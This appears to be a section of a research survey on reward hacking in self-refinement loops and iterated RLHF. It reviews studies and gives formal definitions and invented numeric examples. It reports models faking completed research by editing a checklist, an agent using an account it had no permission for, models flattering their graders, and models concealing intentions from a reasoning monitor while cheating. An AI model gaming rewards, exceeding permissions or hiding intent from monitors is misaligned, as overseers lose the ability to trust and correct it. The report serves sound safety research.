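Revising an answer repeatedly against a judge is a more powerful search than best-of-n. With best-of-n, no answer can become more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. If the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing some trick, best-of-16 has at most a 16-in-a-million chance. A revision loop has no such limit, because a comment in the first round can make the model much more likely to try the trick in the second.

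McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Honesty to Subterfuge* with the models of the time. In one task, a model could earn the reward only by editing a checklist so that it appeared to have completed research it had not done. After each failed attempt, the model saw its reward, reflected on how to improve and tried again. GPT-4o-mini never found the trick in 10,000 separate single attempts, but it did in 2 percent of the runs with reflection. For other models, the share of runs in which they found it rose from just above zero to as much as 97 percent. Since the task offered no honest way to succeed, these figures measure how often models can find the trick through repeated revision, not how often they would cheat when they could also do the work. Reflection alone never led a model to rewrite the code that calculated its reward, the most serious trick they tested for.

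### Tweets and essays

Two research teams named this problem in 2024, but they disagreed about what counts as an instance of it. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes two processes. In *output refinement*, the model uses feedback to revise what it has written. For example, an agent that writes tweets to attract engagement looks back at its earlier tweets and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. In *policy refinement*, the model uses feedback to change how it carries out its task. An agent that pays bills might respond to an error about insufficient funds by moving money out of an account it has no permission to use.

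In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Jane Pan, He and colleagues (2024) looked for a failure in the quality the judge was supposed to measure. They had a model revise 23 personal essays from students' college applications, five times each. GPT-3.5 was both author and judge in one set of runs, and GPT-4 was both in another. The judge gave marks out of 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style, and then an overall mark.

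They also hired human raters with a background in the humanities, who used the same rubric. Three raters marked each essay, and none saw more than one version of it. As a further check, an *offline* judge, the same model with the same rubric, marked every version. It saw one essay at a time and took no part in the loop.

With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop roughly agreed with the human raters about the original essays but scored the revised ones much higher than they did. By the last revision, the human scores had fallen while the judge's remained high. Both kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the human scores stopped improving after the first revision or lost some of their gains in the last few.

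The offline judge's marks stayed close to the human raters', so the model could mark these essays reasonably well. Its marks became inflated only when it could see the earlier drafts and comments. Jane Pan and colleagues showed the author and the judge either one or three previous rounds. When both saw the same number, there was a clear gap between the judge's marks and the humans', and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When one saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one of them saw more history than when both saw one round.

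Jane Pan and colleagues' explanation is that an author and a judge with the same weights and the same history misread the rubric in the same way, so the judge rewards the author's mistakes. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Each setting had only 23 essays, so a real gap could fail to reach significance. They also never paired an author with a judge from a different model, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

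GPT-4 did better. Its marks were still higher than the raters', but the human marks rose again in the later revisions.

### Does a side effect count?

Jane Pan and colleagues object that the tweet experiment departs from the usual meaning of reward hacking. They define reward hacking by one reward function and its proxy, so they count toxicity that rises alongside engagement as a side effect on a second objective. They also point out that the experiment used simulated people, whereas they collected human ratings on the primary objective.

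There is a good case for treating the tweet result as a side effect rather than reward hacking. In the essay experiment, the human raters and the judge used the same rubric, so a goal missing from the rubric can't explain the gap between their marks. In the tweet experiment, the aim was engagement and the tweets got more of it, so the proxy worked as intended. The remedies also differ, because a better judge would have marked the essays more accurately, but even a perfectly accurate measure of engagement would still reward toxic tweets. And if every side effect counted as reward hacking, almost any successful optimisation would qualify once somebody found a harm it caused.

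The argument for Alexander Pan and colleagues' view starts from the formal definitions, under which losing an omitted goal counts as reward hacking as long as the true reward includes that goal. Hardly anyone who asks for popular tweets wants abusive ones, so the true reward presumably includes avoiding abuse. A list of forgotten goals also leaves out the effect of the loop. A single tweet from the same model may be harmless, but toxicity builds up because each tweet starts from the last.

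Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the true reward is. Suppose revisions raise a tweet's engagement from 2 to 6 and its toxicity from 1 to 3. If the true reward is engagement, it rises by 4. If it is engagement minus c times toxicity, it changes by 4 − 2c, which is a loss only if c is above 2. Someone who sides with Alexander Pan and colleagues has to defend a value of c, while someone who sides with Jane Pan and colleagues has to explain why c should be zero. It is clearest for an evaluator to report separately whether the judge misjudged its own criterion and whether anything outside that criterion got worse.

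### Why a widening gap is not enough

Jane Pan and colleagues cite Skalse and colleagues' work as the canonical definition, but their own criterion is different. They count a significant divergence between the judge's scores and the human scores as reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues' definition depends on whether the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, and either condition can hold without the other:

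| Invented case | Judge's score | Human score | Size of gap | Opposite rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise, the judge's faster | 5 → 9 | 5 → 6 | 0 → 3 | No |
| The judge starts too harsh | 4 → 6 | 8 → 7 | 4 → 1 | Yes |
| Only the judge's score rises | 5 → 9 | 5 → 5 | 0 → 4 | No |

The gap between a judge's scores and human raters' scores can widen even when a revision improves the essay, because the judge exaggerates the improvement. For example, if a judge's scores were always exactly twice the human ones, the gap would widen with every improvement, yet optimising the judge's scores would do no harm. The gap can also narrow when a revision makes the essay worse, so the judge and the raters seem closer to agreement.

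The GPT-4 essays look most like the first case. They meet the score-gap criterion, but if the human marks and the judge's marks both rise overall, the later revisions aren't hacking updates. The GPT-3.5 essays are a stronger example of hacking, because their human marks fell late in the loop while the judge's marks stayed inflated. Strictly, a hacking update also requires the judge's score to rise, so an evaluator should compare the last revision with an earlier one that the judge scored lower.

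The third case is a real weakness of the ranking-based definitions, because they require the true reward to fall. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports an example from a system that reviewed contracts. A language model acting as an optimiser repeatedly rewrote the reviewing agent's prompt and kept the versions that scored well. Part of the score came from a judge that compared the agent's explanations with reference ones and gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

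If precision is the true reward, this change is a failure, because anyone who relied on the pass rate would think the agent had improved enormously. It is neither a hacking update nor a fall below the base policy, but it meets the score-gap criterion, because Jane Pan and colleagues explicitly include cases where the score rises but quality stays the same.

The same pattern can occur when training changes the model's weights. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on maths problems against a judge that had no reference answers, with the models' reasoning suppressed. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 percent while accuracy stayed at 20 percent. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, and 55 percent of the wrong answers still passed when judges from three families had to agree. A second judge from another company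 would therefore have given only limited protection.

Wahi also describes a case that meets the stricter definitions. A bug in the data had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses, so the score penalised the agent for correctly pointing out that they were missing. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its task. Both examples come from a single-author field report on the author's own systems, with test suites of 9 to 100 cases, so they show that such failures happen but give little evidence of how often.

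### When a loop declines without being hacked

When a revision loop makes an answer worse, an evaluator needs a control experiment before concluding that the author model exploited the judge. Kim (2026) shows why in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*.

In this experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted pictures of tables into HTML code. The same model then judged the code against the picture, giving a score out of 100 and a list of errors. It revised each table seven times. Afterwards, Kim measured each version's similarity to a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On 476 financial tables from the FinTabNet dataset, average similarity fell from 0.792 for the first version to 0.772 for the last. About 42 percent of the tables got worse and 24 percent got better. On 272 tables from OmniDocBench, a more varied collection, the average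 hardly changed.

Kim then ran the loop again on FinTabNet without the judge. The author model received its previous version and a general instruction to improve it, but no comments. On the 99 tables that both runs completed, average accuracy fell by 0.0122 both with and without the judge's comments, even though the comments made the model change its answer more often. Consecutive versions were identical 54 percent of the time with comments and 84 percent without.

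The more likely cause is that a model told to improve something rewrites parts that were already right. In one example, the first version put a section label in an ordinary cell, as the reference answer did, but the revision spread it across the full width of the table. When Kim told the model to keep the existing structure unless the picture clearly showed an error, the share of tables that lost more than 0.10 fell from 3.6 to 0.8 percent. Neither run included the judge's comments.

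In the run without comments there was no score to raise, so the decline there can't be reward hacking under any definition that requires the score to rise. This holds even if removing the comments doesn't remove the preference behind them, as a sceptic could argue because the judge and the author are the same model. The judge had recommended the change in the section-label example, which supports that objection. Even so, the decline without comments is better described as a bad tendency that the judge happened to share.

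The average decline did not recur when Kim later repeated the runs without comments. Part of the measured loss reflects a disagreement about how to write HTML, and no human readers said which version they found easier to use. The effect also depends on how good the first version is. In a smaller test with 100 tables, the loop raised accuracy by about 0.09 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which started at 0.57, and lowered it by about 0.06 for Kimi K2.6, which started at 0.86.

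Choosing among the versions by the judge's scores didn't repair the damage either. Using the reference answers to pick the best of the eight versions of each FinTabNet table would have raised average accuracy by 0.019 over the first version, but every way of picking by the judge's score gave lower accuracy than the first version. When two versions differed, the judge gave both the same score 49 percent of the time, so its scores often provided no basis for a choice.

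### When the comparison itself is doubtful

A loop can also seem to fail because the evaluator has compared its result with the wrong thing. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026), a small model wrote clinical notes from synthetic doctor-patient conversations. A larger model from a different family checked each note for factual accuracy, completeness, structure and serious fabrications. If a note failed any check, the small model revised the sections with problems, for up to five rounds in total.

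Of the 250 notes, 183 went through more than one round. The judge's completeness score rose for 176 of these, and the average gain across all 183 was 17.3 points. But overlap with the reference notes, which the loop did not optimise, fell for 165. The overlap measure, ROUGE-L, is based on words that appear in the same order in both texts. Fatehi and colleagues checked whether the notes that needed revision had been worse from the start, and found that this explained only a small part of the decline in a related measure of overlap.

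If overlap with the reference notes is the true reward, this is a clear case of reward hacking. The judge's score rose while overlap fell, ending at an average of 0.502, below the first draft's 0.536. But the reference notes are a questionable standard. They scored only 82.5 percent for completeness, and the judge found serious unsupported claims in nine of them, including a medication that nobody had mentioned. Their writers also selected what to include, while the rubric rewarded listing everything, and a longer note will often overlap less with a short one even if it's better.

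Other evidence suggests that the revisions helped. Serious fabrications in the small model's notes fell from 26 in the first drafts to 6 after up to five rounds. The judge that drove the revisions also produced this count, so it isn't independent, but a fabricated test result is a far worse fault than an unusual choice of words. The structure score fell slightly, from 0.803 to 0.777, although the loop was supposed to protect it. Until someone asks clinicians which notes they would rather use, an evaluator can say only that the loop moved the notes away from the references, not whether that made them worse.

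### Treating the whole loop as one policy

The ranking-based definitions compare policies, but a revision loop uses the same model in every round. One way to apply them is to treat the whole procedure as the policy. Let π_N be the rule that turns a task into a final answer using the author model, the judge, their prompts and N rounds of revision. The natural base policy is π₀, which produces the first draft. P(π_N) is then the judge's average score for the final answer, and T(π_N) is the answer's average true reward.

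The definitions apply almost unchanged. The judge's score and the true reward are a hackable pair if going from one number of rounds to another can raise one and lower the other. A round is a hacking update if it raises the judge's score and lowers the true reward compared with the previous round. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the loop has hacked its proxy if the judge's score correlates with the true reward on first drafts, but the final answers have a lower true reward than the first drafts. Khalaf and colleagues' definition also applies, with the number of rounds as the level of optimisation, as long as each round raises the judge's score and takes the answers further from the base policy.

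The judge in the essay experiment could give the same essay different scores depending on the drafts and comments that came before, so its score is not a function of the essay alone. The definitions require the proxy reward to be a fixed function of state and action. It meets this requirement if the state includes the transcript of all earlier rounds and the action is the next revision. The true reward can ignore the transcript, since an admissions officer sees only the essay.

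Invented marks with roughly the pattern of the GPT-3.5 results show what difference this makes:

| Version | Judge that sees the transcript | Judge that sees only the essay | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (π₀) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| After 1 revision (π₁) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| After 3 revisions (π₃) | 8.3 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| After 5 revisions (π₅) | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

With the first judge as the proxy, the pair is hackable, and both steps after π₁ are hacking updates. With the second judge and the same essays, the pair is unhackable over these four policies, because that judge ranks them exactly as the human raters do. Neither case is hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the last revision is still slightly better than the original.

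### What this construction costs

A verdict on reward hacking now applies to the whole revision procedure. Jane Pan and colleagues changed only how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see, and the gap between the judge's scores and human scores changed too. In this framework, each of their settings is a different policy. An evaluator who finds no reward hacking in one loop has learned little about how the same model would behave with another judge, a longer history or a different instruction to revise.

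Using the first draft as the base policy can also hide the cause of a decline. Kim's loop ended up worse on FinTabNet than its first draft, and the judge's scores had a weak positive correlation with accuracy (about 0.10 across the versions), so Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would probably count this as reward hacking. But the loop without comments lost just as much on the tables that both runs completed. If that loop is the base policy, the judge's comments did no harm on average, and the decline no longer counts as reward hacking. The first draft is the right comparison for deciding whether to use a loop at all, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the judge caused the decline needs to run the same number of rounds without it.

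Laidlaw and colleagues' bound on the loss is much less useful for a refinement loop than for best-of-n. It works well for best-of-n because the chi-squared divergence from a single draw is exactly (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) when no two answers tie. In the first table of this section, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8. At n = 4, the bound guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.12, and the actual gain is 0.17. At n = 16, it limits the loss to 0.03, and the actual loss is 0.02. Nobody has a formula for the divergence in a refinement loop. Once the transcript is part of the state, the bound no longer applies, because it requires that the new policy does nothing the base policy never does, and a base policy that stops at the first draft never reaches a state with three rounds of comments. Using a loop without a judge as the base policy doesn't solve this, because its transcripts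 contain no judge's comments.

Measuring the true reward also takes a lot of work, because raters have to do it after several different numbers of rounds. They must not see the transcript, which may sway them as it did the judge. Jane Pan and colleagues produced 920 revised essays from 23 originals, and three people had to mark each one. The judge's score, P(π_N), has to be an average over many scorings, because when Kim had the judge score the same outputs three times, all three scores agreed only 69 percent of the time.

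Scoring only the final answer can also miss harm that happens along the way. An agent that posts each tweet before writing the next affects readers in every round, unlike one that revises an essay privately, so its true reward has to add up the effects of all rounds. Many loops, including Fatehi and colleagues', also stop as soon as the judge is satisfied, so harder cases get more rounds. The policy is then "revise until the judge accepts or five rounds have passed", and an evaluator who compares accepted notes with rejected ones would confuse the effect of revision with the difficulty of the case.

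Finally, the construction works only if the judge and its rubric stay the same for all N rounds.

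## When the model is retrained or the judge is rewritten between rounds

Developers often change the judge on purpose. A reward model is trained on answers from the base policy, so its scores become less reliable as optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of text that were not in the training data. The natural remedy is to collect ratings of the new answers, update the judge and train the policy again. But the definitions of reward hacking are written for a single proxy, and this process uses a new one in each round.

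### One round and its choices

Researchers call this procedure iterated RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied it with a gold judge in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done for a single round. Each round has five steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
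2. The gold judge, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, picks the better response in each pair.
3. The developers decide which comparisons to use, new or old, and train a new reward model on them.
4. They decide whether to combine it with the reward models from earlier rounds.
5. They choose a starting policy and optimise it against the resulting reward for 6,000 steps.

The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and repeated most settings with eight random seeds. They kept the KL penalty very weak, so the policies could change a lot.

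| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The newest, all so far, or a fixed-size sample from every round | All so far worked best |
| Which reward model to optimise | The newest, the mean or minimum of all their scores, or one model with their averaged weights | Little difference between small models; combining scores helped more with larger ones |
| Where to start the policy | The base policy, the last round's policy, or a blend of the last round's starting and final weights | The base policy was the most robust |

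After one round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero. When each round restarted from the base policy, the gold score at that KL divergence stayed positive by the fourth round, regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four in every setting.

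Part of the improvement comes from having more data. By the fourth round, a reward model trained on all the comparisons so far had four times as much data as the first one, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more data reduces overoptimisation. But the models trained only on the newest comparisons also avoided the collapse with no more data than in the first round, so comparisons of recent answers help even when the amount of data stays the same.

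Policies that continued from the last round's policy did badly. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Their outputs had become less varied, so later rounds had little variety to learn from. Policies that restarted from the base policy, with comparisons chosen the same way, improved every time. However, restarting discards whatever the previous policy had learned and limits how far training can go. Blending the weights gave steady gains on average but did not fix the runs that had gone badly wrong early on.

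Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the two distributions first grew more alike, then diverged as the policy moved further from its starting point. They diverged fastest in the first round. This suggests that each new reward model is accurate on answers similar to those it was trained on but can still be exploited on answers unlike them.

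### Repairing a reward instead of replacing it

Wolf and colleagues trained every reward model from scratch. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* instead keeps the designers' reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, the system trains a policy on the corrected reward. A person then compares examples of that policy's behaviour with those of a reference policy, and the system updates the correction to fit the person's choices. The reference policy can be mediocre, because it only has to provide a contrast. In the traffic simulator, for example, the person would see blocked on-ramps next to ordinary driving and choose the ordinary driving.

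Many corrections could explain that choice, such as raising the reward for ordinary driving or lowering the reward for blocking the ramp. The method favours the second, since most known cases of reward hacking come from a proxy that scores some bad behaviour too highly. It also discourages corrections where the original reward already ranked the pair correctly. The method relaxes both tendencies over the rounds, in case the designers' reward was wrong in some other way.

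The method guarantees that if an update leaves the best policy for the repaired reward unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy by the true reward. The argument depends on *regret*, the expected reward a course of action gives up compared with the best one available. Since the policy has not changed, the person has already compared its behaviour with the reference policy's. If the policy were worse, the reference policy would have had less regret in at least one of those comparisons, and the person would have preferred it there. The repaired reward must match every comparison, so it would also have to assign the policy more regret in that case. This is impossible because the policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so its regret under that reward is zero, the lowest possible value.

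The repaired and true rewards are then unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but only on a set of two policies, the reference policy and the best policy for the repaired reward. The repaired reward is also unhackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, with the reference policy as the base. Adding a third policy to the set can break the first guarantee. Suppose the reference policy has a repaired reward of 3 and a true reward of 4, and the best policy for the repaired reward has 10 and 5. The guarantee holds for these two policies because both rewards rise from the first to the second. But if a third policy has a repaired reward of 8 and a true reward of 9, moving from it to the second policy raises the repaired reward to 10 and lowers the true reward to 5.

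The proof also assumes that the person compares every pair of behaviours the two policies can produce, judges them by regret and never makes a mistake. The experiments did not meet these conditions, because they used simulated preferences with some noise. The repaired rewards still produced policies that beat the reference policy in traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose control and the tomato-watering gridworld, and no competing method did better within the same number of comparisons. When the researchers optimised the repaired rewards for longer, the traffic and pandemic policies performed as well or better, but the glucose policy eventually got worse. This is compatible with the guarantee, which does not cover policies that only appear with further training.

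### Rewriting the rubric during training

When a judge works from a rubric, developers can update the criteria without retraining the judge. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* that rubrics mostly list what a good answer should contain, and less often what it should avoid. In one of their examples, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still earns full marks. They also describe models that learned during training to praise their own answers, for instance by announcing that the advice that follows is the most relevant, which often fooled the grader.

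OnlineRubrics looks for such problems before every training step. The current policy and a control policy each write eight answers to a prompt. The control is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. A separate language model compares the answers in pairs, lists differences that the rubric does not cover, and turns them into new weighted criteria. Removing duplicates leaves about eight new criteria per prompt. A grader then scores the answers on both the human-written and the new criteria.

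Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria that an answer either meets or fails, and the rubric contains only some of them. Then

error in the training step ≤ G × (total weight of the missing criteria),

where the error is the distance between the step the rubric produces and the one the true reward would produce, and G measures how strongly the model's weights affect the probabilities of its answers. The reason is that missing criteria can change an answer's reward by no more than their total weight. Each one that developers add therefore tightens the bound. The argument takes for granted that everything in the rubric belongs to the true reward and has the right weight. If the comparing model invents a criterion that nobody cares about, the error may grow, and the bound does not cover that case.

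The table gives results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares the model's answers with another model's.

| Training | Score on the human-written rubrics | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics only | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| New criteria, original model as control | 62.7 | 54.0% | 31.5% |
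| New criteria, previous step as control | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The first column is the most useful because the test rubrics stayed fixed and included none of the new criteria, so the higher scores can't come from a rubric that had become easier to satisfy. The win rates need more caution because training on the human-written rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16 points but left the adjusted one almost unchanged, so most of that gain probably came from longer answers. The new criteria raised the adjusted rate by about 2 to 3 points above the fixed rubrics, a real but much smaller improvement than the increase from 46.4 to 55.0 percent.

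When the control is the policy from the previous step, both policies may have already learned to praise themselves, and comparing them may then show no difference to turn into a criterion. The published algorithm also starts each step with an empty list of new criteria, so a criterion that caught a trick earlier may be missing later. Comparing with the original model would still expose the trick. The two controls worked about equally well, so this problem did not show up in the results, but the training runs were fairly short.

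### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revise the rubric before reinforcement learning begins. Their system, RubricArmor, has a language model write an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. Such an answer might correctly name Paris as the capital of France, then place it in Asia. If a quality judge confirms the defect, a repair agent rewrites the rubric. The system accepts the new version only if the bad answer now loses marks and a review agent finds the other criteria intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted change.

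Yang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score. Average accuracy was 77.1 percent, compared with 74.0 percent for the best competing method and 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. When the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, accuracy fell to 71.7 percent. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The gains came quickly and then levelled off. The number of criteria hardly changed, rising from 4.4 to 4.7 per question on one benchmark.

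Because the rubric is finished before training starts, the usual definitions apply to the trained model unchanged, which is a considerable advantage for an evaluator. But the attacks come from a model imitating what a policy might do, and the real policy may find something else. The attacker, quality judge, repair agent and review agent also run on the same underlying model, so a defect that this model cannot recognise is likely to get past all of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can pass into the rubric. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which improves rubrics by testing them on pairs of artificial answers, has a similar limitation because the model that compares the answers may misjudge those it cannot verify, such as complex code.

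### When the judge shares the model's errors

The most extreme form of joint adaptation uses one model as both policy and judge, so that every update changes both. Yuan and colleagues' *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) is an early example, and many later methods for training without human labels build on the same idea. The approach is attractive because a better model might also be a better judge, but the policy and the judge may make the same mistakes.

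Zhou's experiment, in which a judge accepted more and more answers while accuracy stayed at 20 percent, used this kind of loop. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them itself. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Because training also changed the judge, the higher acceptance rate could have meant that the judge had become more lenient. Zhou tested this by freezing the original judge and giving it wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65 percent of the earlier ones and 89 percent of the later ones, so the wrong answers had become more convincing to that judge.

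How far this can go depends on how often the model is right. Let A be its accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's acceptance rate exceeds the true accuracy by

(1 − A) × f − A × m,

which can never be more than 1 − A. For the model that was right about 20 percent of the time, the limit was 0.79 and the measured gap was 0.74. When the model could reason at length and started with an accuracy of 84 percent, the limit was 0.16 and the gap 0.09. A loop of this kind is therefore most dangerous on problems that the model can't yet solve, where developers may have the strongest reason to use it.

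Adding judges did not solve the problem. After training, judges from three model families all accepted 255 wrong answers that at least one of them had rejected before, including 117 that all three had rejected. When Zhou required the approval of all three judges during training, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by a larger judge that was not used in training also rose, from 56 to 85 percent.

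Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's worked much better. In a test on answers from an already trained model, the judge then accepted 1.2 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 71.9 percent when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. Zhou also trained a model against a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can match exactly. With a small judge that usually got programming problems wrong, answering first made the gap slightly larger. The model's accuracy also stayed roughly the same despite the better reward.

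These failures do not always occur. With a Gemma model as both policy and judge, the acceptance rate rose significantly in only three of five runs. Judges can also pass on the opposite error. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a judge's mild doubt about a certain kind of correct answer can make the trained model consistently refuse to give such answers, even though it has the knowledge to do so. Using several judges does not remove this error if they share the doubt.

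### Does updating the judge help?

Wang and colleagues warn, as part of a hypothesis, that when policies and judges adapt to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. They cite two studies for this. In Wolf and colleagues' study, the gap between proxy and gold scores shrank. Baker and colleagues' study fits the claim better, because models trained against a monitor that read their reasoning learned to conceal their intentions while they continued to cheat.

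Different sources of correction explain some of the apparent conflict in the evidence. Each round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment added new comparisons from a gold judge that the policy had not been trained against directly. Zhou's loop received no outside information. OnlineRubrics falls between the two, because people wrote the original criteria but a language model chose the new ones. Updating a judge can correct an error only if someone or some test can recognise it, so more rounds won't help if every participant overlooks it.

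The more encouraging experiment is also limited because Wolf and colleagues treated the gold judge's preferences as the truth, so they could not detect the gold judge's own mistakes. Human raters make mistakes, and Zhou cites work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead them. If raters consistently overlook some kind of error, fresh ratings in each round may only teach the reward model to overlook it more reliably. There are good reasons to update the judge with outside information, but closer agreement between the judge and the raters or gold judge it learns from does not prove that both are right.

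### Giving each round its own proxy

An evaluator cannot simply compare the average scores from two rounds. The usual reward model predicts that people prefer answer y to answer z with probability

1 / (1 + exp(R(z) − R(y))),

where R is its score. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. An average of 3 in the second round and 4 in the third may reflect nothing more than a shift in the scale.

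The simplest solution is to number the proxies. Let π_k be the policy after round k and P_k the expected score from the judge in that round. Round k is then a hacking update if

P_k(π_k) > P_k(π_{k−1}) and T(π_k) < T(π_{k−1}).

The same judge scores both policies, so shifts in its scale between rounds don't distort the comparison. This method uses Opryshko and colleagues' definition with a new proxy in each round, and it works as long as the judge stays fixed within the round. With OnlineRubrics, a round lasts only one training step, so the evaluator would have to save the criteria from that step and use them to score both policies.

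The three examples that follow are this report's own. They show what the numbering can and can't do.

### Safe steps that lead to an unsafe proxy

Skalse and colleagues point out that unhackability is not transitive, so a developer who checks each new reward only against the previous one could still end up with a reward that is hackable with respect to the first. Their example is a reward that gives every policy the same value. It is unhackable with respect to any other reward, so it could come between two rewards that completely disagree.

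The same thing can happen with more sensible rewards. Suppose a robot can clean the attic, the kitchen, both or neither, and its designers revise the reward for the two rooms from (2, 1) to (1, 1) and then to (1, 2):

| Plan | First reward (2, 1) | Second reward (1, 1) | Third reward (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic only | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 3 |

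The first and second rewards never rank two plans in opposite orders, and neither do the second and third. But the first reward ranks the attic above the kitchen and the third ranks the kitchen above the attic, so the first and third rewards are a hackable pair. If the first reward was the true one, two revisions that each passed the check have produced a proxy that can be hacked.

The problem arises because the middle reward treats the two rooms as equal, which leaves the next revision free to rank either one higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that the first and last rewards in the chain are always unhackable with respect to each other if both are simplifications of the middle one, meaning that they only turn some of its preferences into ties. Because other chains can have this problem, a developer should compare every new rubric with the original one, or with the best available statement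 of the goal.

The example works only because the robot follows fixed plans. If it can act at random, even the first revision fails. Cleaning only the attic on 90 percent of runs earns 1.8 under the first reward and 0.9 under the second, while cleaning only the kitchen on every run earns 1 under both.

### Two improvements that end in a loss

Suppose two judges score three drafts of an essay. The author revises draft a into draft b while the first judge is in use, then revises b into c after the second judge has replaced the first.

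| Draft | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 3 |
| b | 3 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 2 |

The first revision raises the first judge's score from 2 to 3, and the second revision raises the second judge's score from 1 to 2. The training log would show two successful rounds, even though both judges score the final draft below the original.

A comparison of only the first and last drafts would show a bad result but would not find reward hacking either, because neither judge's score rose between them. The numbered definition does find it, and which revisions count depends on the true reward. If the true reward is the first judge's score, the second revision is a hacking update. If it is the second judge's score, the first revision is a hacking update. If it is the average of the two, the true reward falls from 2.5 to 2 to 1.5, and both revisions are hacking updates.

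In general, if a fixed true reward is lower at the end than at the start, at least one round must have lowered it. If every round also raised its own judge's score, any round that lowered the true reward was a hacking update. So numbering the proxies is enough to detect that hacking occurred somewhere, provided that the true reward stays fixed and someone measures it after every round.

Such measurements are expensive, but a check that needs no new human ratings would have caught this case. Developers can save every version of the judge and the policy, then have each judge score every policy. If the current judge ranks the latest policy below an earlier one, something has gone wrong. The check fails if all the judges miss the same flaw.

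### Which round to compare with

In the third example, the true reward is 50 for the base policy, then 58, 55 and 52 after rounds one, two and three. Each round raises the score from its own judge.

| Round | True reward | Change from the previous round | Change from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | +8 | +8 |
| 2 | 55 | −3 | +5 |
| 3 | 52 | −3 | +2 |

The second and third rounds are hacking updates. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, though, no hacking has occurred, because the final policy is still better than the base policy. The same disagreement arises for a single training run, but with iterated training it may also be unclear which policy is the base. If developers treat each round as a new project and use the previous round's policy as its base, the second round counts as hacked, provided that its judge's scores correlate with the true reward on that base policy's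 answers.

Moving the base also makes a gradual decline easier to overlook. A developer who tolerates a loss of up to 3 points per round would accept both the second and the third round, and could keep accepting such losses indefinitely. The same thing can happen with a KL penalty. When Wolf and colleagues blended the weights from the last round, they measured the penalty from the new starting point, so the total distance from the original model could keep growing.

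If every round restarts from the base policy, the three policies are separate attempts that all began at 50. Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison with the base policy is then the natural one, and by that measure all three attempts succeeded. The fall from 58 to 52 still matters because it shows that the later judges were worse guides than the first. The developers should use the first policy and find out what went wrong with the judges.

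### When the revision changes the goal

In the cases so far, the true reward stayed the same while the judge changed. But developers may also add a criterion because what they want has changed, and an evaluator has to know whether the true reward changed too.

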